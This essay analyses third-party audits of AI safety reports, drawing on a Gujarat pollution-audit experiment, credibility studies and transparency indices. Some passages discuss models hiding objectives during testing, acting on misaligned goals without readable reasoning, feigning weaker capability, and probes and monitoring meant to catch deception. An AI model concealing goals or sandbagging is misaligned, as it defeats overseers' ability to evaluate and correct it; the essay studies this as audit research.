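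The experiment offers some evidence about individual parts of the reform. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest. But the bonuses began for every auditor in the reformed group at once, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the usual system after a recent back-check of their work there.

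The experiment compared two kinds of audit and had no group of plants that reported without an auditor. The audits were also compulsory, and the reports went to a regulator. The experiment is strong evidence that the terms of an auditor's job affect whether the auditor reports the truth, but it doesn't show how much an audit improves what a company chooses to publish.

The regulator acted on the results in January 2015 by adopting random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

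### Whether readers believe assured reports

In laboratory experiments on readers, participants see a company's report and rate how much they believe it or say whether they would invest. The researcher keeps the text the same and changes only the assurance, so any difference in responses comes from the assurance. These experiments measure the report's credibility but not its accuracy.

In *Impact of assurance and assurer's professional affiliation on financial analysts' assessment*, Pflugrath, Roebuck and Simnett (2011) asked financial analysts in Australia, Britain and the United States to judge the credibility of corporate social responsibility reports. The reports were assured by accountants, by sustainability consultants or not at all. Analysts in all three countries found assured reports more credible, especially when the company belonged to an industry where assurance was common. American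 analysts found reports assured by accountants more credible than those assured by consultants, while Australian and British analysts saw little difference. It is hard to tell which group was right, because studies of restatements disagree about whether accountants are better at correcting errors.

*The impact of corporate social responsibility assurance on investor decisions* reports an experiment with non-professional investors in China. Assurance made participants more willing to invest, partly because it made the information more credible.

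In *Too Good To Be True*, Baier, Göttsche and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when the assurer checks only some topics, as in 87% of the 61 assurance statements in a study they cite. They say most earlier research, including Cheng, Green and Ko (2015), instead compared companies with and without assurance.

Baier and colleagues varied whether the assurer had checked more or fewer of the important topics, and whether readers learned which ones from the wording of the assurance statement or from visual marks throughout the report. Checking more of the important topics raised credibility when only the statement identified them, but lowered it when the report marked them visually. Baier and colleagues think readers mistook the marks for an attempt to make the company look more credible than it deserved, and they advise companies against marking topics more explicitly. That advice may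 help a company that wants readers to believe its report, but following it would make it harder for those readers to see which pages an outsider had checked.

### Limited assurance and too much confidence

Readers also need to know how thorough the check was, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they can tell. In a 2009 study that Baier and colleagues describe, 126 master's students rated reports with limited assurance about as credible as reports with reasonable assurance. Shareholders in an earlier study did recognize differences between levels of assurance.

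Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, compared 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, with 110 experienced auditors. Everyone read about a fictional electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water. The company's report showed that it had beaten its target for the year, and an auditor's report gave either limited or reasonable assurance. Participants then used 11-point scales to rate their confidence that the information was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

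Both groups were less confident when the assurance was limited, but the students were then significantly more confident than the auditors (p = 0.040, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the groups did not really differ). With reasonable assurance, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.665). The evidence that the gap depends on the level of assurance is weaker, because that test (p = 0.042) counted only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would not have met the usual cut-off of 0.05.

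The experiment uses the auditors' confidence as a benchmark, but auditors could be wrong about the value of their own work. The experiment may also understate the problem among real readers. Participants had to answer questions about the level of assurance correctly before they could continue, whereas an investor skimming a report may never notice the word "limited".

Two recent studies of AI come close to these questions, though they concern labels and certificates rather than audits of developers' reports. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) looks at automated investment advisers. It also reviews earlier research on certificates, which had mixed results. Seals on shopping websites increased trust, but a 2024 study found no effect from AI certification labels.

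*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people who used a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy slightly lowered two measures of trust, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how susceptible people were to the AI's advice. If audit statements work similarly, surveys asking readers whether they trust a system card may be a poor guide to whether an audit changes their decisions.

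### When credibility rises without accuracy

The Gujarat results show how far a favourable audit reading could be trusted. Under the usual system, auditors reported 85% of readings as within the limit, but only 56% were, so at most 66% of the favourable readings were true (56 divided by 85). Under the reformed system, at most 92% were true.

A reader who knew only that 56% of readings complied would have been 56% confident that any given plant complied. The usual audit justified raising that by at most 10 points, to 66%. But a reader who mistook the usual audit for a reformed one would have been about 92% confident, at least 26 points more than was justified. Both kinds of auditor filled in the same form, so the reader could not have spotted the mistake from the form alone.

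In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's reviews of them were mostly a formality. Investors and customers who read a company's report usually know much less about how its auditor worked. The experiments on readers suggest that such people give a company credit for having an auditor and may adjust too little when the auditor's check was light. This contrast between insiders and outside readers is an inference from separate studies, since the Gujarat experiment did not test outside readers and the experiments on readers did not vary accuracy.

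An audit can leave readers worse off than no audit if they trust it too much. For example, an insurer might plan to test an AI model before covering a company that uses it, then cancel the tests because an outsider has reviewed the system card. If the outsider checked only a few pages, the insurer has replaced useful tests with a review that covers very little.

### Measuring an AI claim twice

*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, says it is reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reform would produce similar results in other audit markets. Duflo and colleagues warn, however, that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Whether the results would extend to AI depends largely on whether anyone can measure an audited claim a second time.

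Some claims in AI safety reports can be checked by repeating the measurement. If a developer reports that its model refused 97% of harmful requests, a second evaluator can rerun the test with the same model, prompts and grading rules. The result will vary a little between runs, as pollution varies between days, but a large gap would show that something was wrong. An organization that paid AI auditors centrally could have a random fifth of such results rechecked and pay auditors a bonus for accuracy, much as in the Gujarat pollution audits.

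A second reviewer can only offer another opinion on a claim that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, because there is no measurement to repeat. If the two reviewers disagree, their disagreement does not show which of them is wrong. Bonuses for agreement could even do harm by rewarding auditors for guessing what the second reviewer will think.

Duflo and colleagues mention a possible substitute from economic theory, which is to change something at random and see whether the auditor reports it. In AI, a developer or regulator could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model and give it to the auditor without warning. This would test the auditor even if no one knew the model's true level of risk. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so finding them would not prove that the auditor had found everything that mattered.

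Random assignment and central payment would make evaluators less dependent on the developers they assess, and neither requires a second measurement. But the experiment does not show that these changes would work without back-checks. Yearly reassignment could also be wasteful if an auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex cases.

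The plants' response may be the hardest part to reproduce among AI developers. The plants cut pollution under the threat of closure, and they could not remove a pollutant from the auditor's form. A developer that publishes a safety report voluntarily may face no penalty for a bad finding, and it can usually delete the claim from the report.

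## How model cards and safety reports differ from financial reports

It is easier for a developer to delete a claim from a safety report than for a company to leave a bank loan out of its annual accounts. An accounting standard requires the company to report its debts, the bank has its own record of the loan, and without the loan the books would not show where the money came from. Auditors get some of the same help from environmental reports, since most cover a fixed year and many companies calculate emissions by a common method, but they get less from AI safety reports.

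| Feature | Financial report | AI safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | An accounting standard sets them | The developer mostly chooses them |
| What counts as important | Accountants share a definition of materiality | Developers and auditors have no shared definition |
| Timing | A fixed period, usually a year | A new model, or a schedule the developer sets |
| Omissions | Some show up when the accounts don't reconcile | The remaining figures give no sign of them |
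| Corrections | Rules cover restatements | The developer decides case by case |
| Standard for judging results | Outside bodies write the rules | The developer writes the thresholds |
| Changes after publication | The year is over | The model may change |

### Contents, materiality and omissions

Financial auditors give an opinion on whether a company's financial statements follow a named standard. Safety reports have no comparable standard. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

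Developers describe even the same test differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. All three developers used versions of one virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, which show the statistical uncertainty in a score, but no scores for human experts. The other two gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. An index that counted both items would rate the three equally on these points, while one that counted only confidence intervals would put Google DeepMind first and one that counted only expert scores would put it last.

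Puhlfürß and colleagues compiled 43 requirements from ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and model cards, and found that developers write mostly about capability and reliability and neglect explainability, user autonomy and fairness. An index built from the guidelines would therefore give model cards lower scores than an index built from existing cards. Similarly, an auditor without an outside list of what a report should contain can check whether its claims are true but has little basis for objecting to what is missing.

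Materiality is harder to define for safety than for money. Financial auditors often start from a percentage of profit, such as 5%. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 970 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the true number is 960. The error hardly matters if the ten unreported answers repeat textbook material, but it matters a great deal if one of them would help someone make a biological weapon.

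Anthropic has a definition similar to materiality, but it applies only to redactions. Under its policy, a risk report is "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The company's own officers, board or trust decide whether a report meets this definition. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) instead grades each problem by whether it is likely to change the report's key conclusion. This is workable, but an error in a figure can leave the conclusion intact and still matter to an insurer who needed that figure for another purpose. Two auditors who find the same error may therefore disagree about whether to mention it.

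Bookkeeping exposes some omissions automatically. Suppose a company starts the year with $10 million in cash and records $50 million coming in and $45 million going out, so it should have $15 million left. If the bank confirms only $12 million, the auditor knows that something is wrong, even without knowing what. Test results have no comparable total to check against. A developer can run twelve tests for dangerous capabilities and publish accurate results for only nine, and an auditor who checks those nine will find no error. To find the other three, the auditor needs a list from another source, such as the log of jobs run on the company's computers or a test plan registered in advance. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, calls risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

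### Reports on a moving subject

Financial reports follow a fixed schedule, whereas most safety reports are tied to the release or update of a model. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a risk assessment before a release or significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic's risk reports are closer to financial reports because they come out at regular intervals and each describes the company's models as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

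Because developers publish model cards by model, it is unclear what a researcher should score. A developer that publishes one full card scoring 80 points and four short cards for minor updates scoring 30 each has an average of 40. A competitor that describes its four minor updates in an appendix to the full card scores at least 80. The researcher could score everything a developer published in a year as one document, but some developers will have released five models that year and others none. An auditor also has to finish by the launch date, which the developer may move to an earlier date.

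Accounting rules also specify when companies must correct past figures and how they must show the change. AI developers decide this for themselves. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 had one version dated February 11, 2026 and another dated March 3. METR (2026) reviewed each separately and committed to publishing another review if changes to the public text materially affected its opinions. Readers can follow what happened because METR documented it. If a developer edits an online card without notice, researchers cannot find the correction by counting restatements, as they did with company reports. They would have to save dated copies of the card and compare them.

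Developers can also change their thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research because readers could interpret it as a doubling of either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic had meant the rate of progress. Doubling productivity need not double progress, so a model could have crossed the threshold on one reading but not the other. In May the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It publishes all versions of the policy and logs the changes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025), but the developers still write the frameworks.

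An index usually gives a point for stating a threshold, even a lenient one. An auditor can do better by naming the version of the threshold used and reporting whether the model would also have passed under the previous version.

A developer may update a model or adjust its safeguards after the report comes out. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards described in a risk report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next one, so a description can be out of date for months. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes "documentation decay", in which safety information becomes detached from the modified copies that people use. An index score for the original card does not change when people modify the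 model. An auditor's conclusion needs to specify the model version and a date, or readers may apply it to a model that the auditor never saw.

### What a test result measures

A bank balance exists whether or not anyone reports it, and two auditors who ask the bank will get the same number. Evaluators produce a model's test score by running the test, and the score depends on the prompts, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the format of the answers. They use the term "elicitation" for the work of drawing out a model's best performance.

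Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of attempts. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success as a pass, the model will pass with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, and which one better reflects the risk depends on whether a real attacker could also try ten times and recognize the right answer.

The format of a test can hide a difference between models. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later used its recommended version, in which a model must identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on that version, and suggest that the easier one may have been unable to separate the two models. An auditor could have correctly confirmed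 both scores of 59%, and readers would still have missed the improvement.

A model can also score higher when testers put more effort into eliciting its abilities. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks of more than tens of minutes, but METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR did not consider this strong evidence of danger, largely because such setups are costly and impractical. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

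Financial reports also contain judgements. A bank has to estimate how many borrowers will default, and honest accountants may disagree. But after a few years the bank knows how many did default and can improve its method. Estimates of catastrophic risk get much less feedback, because a year without a catastrophe is unsurprising whether the annual risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test as described without confirming the developer's conclusion about safety. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological test scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Even if every figure in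 the original report was accurate, it lacked this comparison with human experts, which mattered most.

### Claims that tests may be unable to support

Some safety claims are about what a model lacks, such as a hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify such claims, however well evaluators run them. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence that a capability is present, or as a measure of bias or robustness, but object to laws and policies that treat them as proof that a hidden objective is absent.

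The strength of the argument depends on how well a model can conceal a hidden objective. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and the model then passes every test. Suppose also that a model without a hidden objective would always pass. If a model with one would always pass too, the probability stays at 10%. If it would fail nine times out of ten, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%.

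The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is to show that the model cannot hide an objective before relying on its good behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, and also accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. But it thought the model could in theory act on misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. METR also noted that a misaligned model might benefit from appearing less capable than it was. The reply is therefore reasonable for weaker models but becomes less convincing as models get better at deception.

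A developer can also restrict a model's access and monitor its actions, to try to limit what it could do even if it had a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu respond that laws often require an answer to a different question. For many readers of a safety report, though, it is more useful to know what the model could do under these limits, and an auditor can test the monitoring directly.

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods like this are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, so they would require several kinds of internal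 evidence to agree. They would change their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release by testing behaviour alone.

For now, an auditor should avoid certifying that a model has no hidden objective. It would be more honest to report that the tests found none and to state how many deliberately planted objectives the same tests had caught.

### Details that should stay secret

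Some disclosures make a report worse. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a full description of the training methods would help competitors. An index that gives a point for every disclosure would raise a developer's score for publishing either.

However, redactions can also hide embarrassing results. SB 53 allows them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains that developers must describe and justify any redactions and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report, but warns that its justifications will often be "very high-level". A reader told only that a passage contained commercially sensitive information can't tell whether it was really a trade secret.

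An auditor who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a safety report can help readers judge whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic gave METR both versions of its 2025 sabotage report and asked it to assess the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted passages were material to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions covered details of training, data filtering, internal research and differences between models. METR found them justified and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred.

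METR also recommended that Anthropic summarize the redacted explanation of how it ruled out dramatic differences in capability between certain models. The final version states that Anthropic shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, but omits the estimate. METR agreed with that redaction but considered the hidden content material to its assessment, so the public has to trust METR on one step of the argument. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate which of its conclusions draw on non-public evidence, so that readers at least know where they are relying on trust.

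This remedy works only for text that the developer wrote and then removed. If a draft never mentioned a failed test, the auditor has no redaction to assess.

### One card under two scoring rules

In this invented example, a coder scores the system card of a developer called Cedar on twelve items. Under the plain rule, the coder gives a point for each item that readers can see in the card. Under the adjusted rule, the coder drops items that do not apply and also gives a point for withheld information if an outside auditor has seen it and confirmed that there is good reason to withhold it.

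| Item | Cedar's public card | Plain | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version tested | Named | 1 | 1 |
| Sources of training data | Described | 1 | 1 |
| Number of biology test questions | Given | 1 | 1 |
| Example of a biology question | Withheld, with auditor's confirmation | 0 | 1 |
| Elicitation methods | Withheld, no outside confirmation | 0 | 0 |
| Scores of human experts | Given | 1 | 1 |
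| Agreement between human graders | Software graded the answers | 0 | Not applicable |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Missing | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts that defeated the safeguards | Withheld, with auditor's confirmation | 0 | 1 |
| Monitoring of internal use | Described | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards for downloaded copies | Nobody can download the model | 0 | Not applicable |
| Incidents since the last card | Missing | 0 | 0 |
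| Score | | 5/12 = 42% | 7/10 = 70% |

If Cedar published the prompts that defeated its safeguards, its plain score would rise to 50%, even though the card would be more dangerous. Its adjusted score would stay at 70%. Without the confirmation requirement, a coder could accept Cedar's word for all three withheld items and give it 80%, and Cedar could then raise its score by withholding more.

The adjusted rule is fairer to Cedar, but it gives points for the audit itself, so it can't be used to test whether audits improve reports. Without the auditor's confirmation, the same text would score 5/10, or 50%. A researcher should use that score for the comparison and report the confirmed items separately. Ideally, the researcher would first remove any item that no responsible developer would publish.

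### Proposed templates

Chae and colleagues propose documenting open-weight models in three layers: a model card that describes the model, an acceptable use policy that lists permitted and prohibited uses, and a licence that makes the policy enforceable. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields on safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Safety sections often relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without specifying what the developer had tested.

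Chae and colleagues propose a safety card on which developers would report which other models influenced a model, how they trained it to behave safely, and how it fails under realistic misuse. This would give an auditor more claims to check. As future work, they suggest cryptographic signatures and machine-readable records, which could keep the information attached to modified copies. But the template is not meant for models that stay on the developer's own servers, so it would do little to improve the system cards of most leading developers. Chae and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may report selectively and recommend outside audits as one remedy.

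*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results on 5,816 models, so developers don't have to fill in another form. The software flags missing test settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported each score and whether scores are comparable. This partly makes up for the missing reconciliation, because two independent reports of the same score can expose an error or a difference in method. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

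Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, so those results could not be compared. Evaluation Cards also cannot show the results of tests that a developer kept private, which include many of the most important safety tests.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is the closest of the three proposals to an accounting standard, though it covers only a small part of a safety report. It sets out 28 specific criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For example, a developer has to state which scores would show that a dangerous capability was present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. That makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the result. A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. Developers can withhold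 sensitive details without penalty if they share them with an independent party that provides a statement about them, much as in Cedar's adjusted score.

Applying the criteria still takes judgement. Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, usually had two people score each test separately, then settled disagreements by discussion or occasionally by vote. They also showed the results to the developers before finalizing them. All three reports missed the same seven criteria, including those for giving an example question and describing elicitation in full.

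McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a report can satisfy it even if the tests are badly flawed. It also scores only the tests that appear in a report. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory test and 8 of 22 on a set of longer questions about biological risk, an average of 46% for the two. If OpenAI had left out the second test, the figure would have been 55%. A further criterion could prevent such omissions from raising a score by requiring developers to list every test they ran, including those whose results they withhold. An auditor could check the list against the company's logs.

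## What scores of AI developers' disclosures show about audits

Researchers have often compared the environmental reports of companies with and without assurance, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI developers' safety reports. The nearest substitutes are public scores of what developers disclose. Readers can learn little about audits by comparing the scores of developers that name outside evaluators with the scores of those that don't, because of what the scores measure and because there are so few developers.

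### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since October 2023. It covers companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it has published enough information. In the current version, 34 indicators cover the resources that went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release. The index uses presence scoring with equal weights, so the total measures how many of these indicators a company's disclosures cover.

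*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored one flagship model from each of 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies wrote reports addressing the indicators. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then sent each company its provisional scores and invited corrections.

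The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in each earlier edition. Wan and colleagues do not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If both scorers awarded points in 35% of decisions, chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and kappa is (0.894 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or roughly 0.77. The assumed 35% is a little below the final average because scores rose after companies replied. Kappa changes little if the rate is 31% (0.75) or 41% (0.78).

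Some of that agreement is easy to reach, because a scorer who knew only that IBM discloses nearly everything and xAI very little would already beat chance. If chance agreement is worked out separately for each company from its final score, kappa falls to about 0.72. Both estimates lie between 0.667 and 0.80, the range in which Krippendorff advised drawing only tentative conclusions. (His advice was about alpha, which is almost identical to kappa for two coders and many yes-or-no decisions.)

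The scorers' disagreements have little effect on the totals. They disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, and if they had settled each one by coin toss, a company's total would rarely have moved by more than 3 points. Disagreement could therefore account for the one-point difference between DeepSeek and Meta, but not for IBM's 23-point lead.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October, still says the index is in its third edition.

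### Why the average rose and then fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their methods in 2024 and again in 2025, so the rise and fall may not mean that developers became more open and then less so.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* applied the same indicators as the 2023 edition to 14 developers, up from 10. The researchers had searched for public information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise in scores.

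The indicators also changed in 2025. Only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. For example, companies used to earn a point for loosely describing what a model could do, but to earn it now they have to list the capabilities they specifically optimized for late in training.

Fewer companies also took part, with seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted submitting reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and the six others averaged 25. Some of this gap reflects how open the companies are in general. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log or terms of use, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than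 the overall one, so the lack of a company-written report probably lowered the others' overall scores considerably.

The 17-point fall in the average score is also partly due to a change in which companies were scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which the index had never scored before, averaged 21.5. For the nine companies in both editions, the published changes imply an average fall of only 5 or 6 points. Two of the nine improved, IBM by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, by 16.

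Some of the decline came from developers disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) but gave no figure for the newer one. Even so, a developer that hired its first auditor in 2025 could easily have scored lower that year for reasons unrelated to the audit.

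### Points for having evaluators

Two of the 100 indicators concern outside evaluation. One covers whether the company discloses the parties it contracted to evaluate the model's risks, and the other covers outsiders who evaluated the model before its release. A developer that names its evaluators therefore gains points for having them, which is the same circularity found in environmental indices that reward assurance.

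Wan and colleagues name the five companies that earned the first point but not those that earned the second. The published totals for the five risk indicators imply that only IBM and Writer earned the second, so both indicators can be removed from every score.

| Company | Names contracted evaluators | Score out of 100 | Without the two indicators, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | 93 |
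| Writer | No | 72 | 71 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 66 | 65 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 46 | 45 |
| Google | No | 41 | 41 |
| Amazon | Yes | 39 | 38 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | 34 |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | 32 |
| Meta | No | 31 | 31 |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | 26 |
| Mistral | No | 18 | 18 |
| Midjourney | No | 14 | 14 |
| xAI | No | 14 | 14 |

The five companies that name contracted evaluators average 56.2 points and the other eight average 31.0, a gap of 25.2. Without the two indicators, the gap is 24.1. A stricter researcher might also remove eight indicators on related matters, such as bug bounties, legal protection for outside researchers, coordination with governments and outside access to training data. Even if the five companies had earned all eight of those points and the others none, the gap would still be about 16 points.

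The index records whether a company *discloses* its evaluators, so dividing companies by this indicator separates those that disclose more from those that disclose less. The companies that disclose more will tend to score higher on everything else, so any gap that remains after removing the indicator from the scores should not be credited to evaluators.

One way to check is to divide the same companies by an indicator unrelated to evaluators. The five that disclose how much data they trained on (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer) average 17 points more than the other eight, though stating the size of a dataset presumably doesn't improve a company's other disclosures. The five that disclose giving outside researchers free credits for using their models (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) lead by 26.5 points, slightly more than the companies with named evaluators do.

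A fair comparison would need a record of audits from a source other than the developers' disclosures, such as the auditors' publications or a public register. The researcher could then remove the two indicators and compare scores on the rest. This would remove the circularity, but open companies might still be more likely to allow audits.

### What companies added after seeing their scores

After receiving their provisional scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, or about one point for every two indicators they addressed. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

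The average of 9.71 probably covers only seven of the 13 companies. Scores are whole numbers, and no whole-number total divided by 13 rounds to 9.71, but 68 divided by seven does. These are likely the seven companies that had written their own reports. If so, the average describes companies that had already agreed to cooperate, and is weak evidence of how xAI or Midjourney would respond to an outsider's questions.

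The gain is still the best evidence in any of these indices that outside scrutiny leads companies to disclose more. The two scores covered the same companies, models and indicators and were only a few weeks apart, so a company's general openness can't explain the change.

But not every point represents new information. Some points may reflect information that was already public. For the six companies that did not write reports, the AI agent found information that the human searchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, so the scorers could well have missed things elsewhere too. Other points may have come from scorers misreading a disclosure, and Wan and colleagues attribute a small number of changes to applying the criteria consistently. Companies also have an incentive to challenge missing points but not to report undeserved ones, which pushes scores upwards.

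A future edition could separate these explanations with little extra work. For every point gained, the researchers could record whether the information was already public before they sent the provisional score. They could also send scores to a random half of the companies a month early, then measure how much the other half published during that month without being asked.

The index does seem to have brought out new information on one topic, security. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect their models from theft. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored how well 16 signatories had kept their promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They found the least evidence for the commitment on model theft, on which 11 of the 16 had published nothing by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index,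 8 of 13 companies earned the point for describing their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that the index led some of them to make new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the size of the change. Anthropic and Google both earned the security point, although they have cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

This work was not an audit, because the researchers had no access to internal records. They could ask companies for missing answers but could not tell whether the answers they got were false. An auditor could ask the same questions with more authority and might get more answers, but might get fewer if companies left out claims they could not support.

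### Developers' reports and outsiders' reports

Another set of scores seems at first to show that outsiders produce much better reports than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from the developers, and 20 included both developers' tests of their own models and tests by others.

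The study scored the sources on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. On a scale from 0 to 3, the developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and the third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of this gap comes from how the two kinds of source were sampled. Reuel and colleagues started from a list of models and collected whatever each developer had published about them. A release report that did not mention privacy stayed in the sample and scored 0 for privacy. To find third-party papers, they searched for evaluations of each topic and kept the peer-reviewed ones. A paper found by searching for privacy evaluations was therefore very unlikely to score 0 for privacy. If outsiders considered testing a model but never did, there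 was no paper to score.

The averages suggest that topics left unaddressed were counted differently for the two groups. If a paper that examined only bias had scored 0 on the other six topics, it could have averaged at most 3/7, or 0.43. Outsiders could therefore average 2.64 only if most of the topics they did not examine were left out of the calculation.

How much of the gap this explains depends on how often developers said nothing. If they covered a topic in 40% of cases, their average for the topics they did cover would be 0.77 / 0.4, or about 1.9, and the gap would shrink from 1.87 points to about 0.7. If they covered a topic in only 29% of cases, the average would be 2.64 and the gap would disappear. If they covered 60%, the average would be about 1.3, and outsiders would still score clearly higher. Reuel and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers can work out the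 real share.

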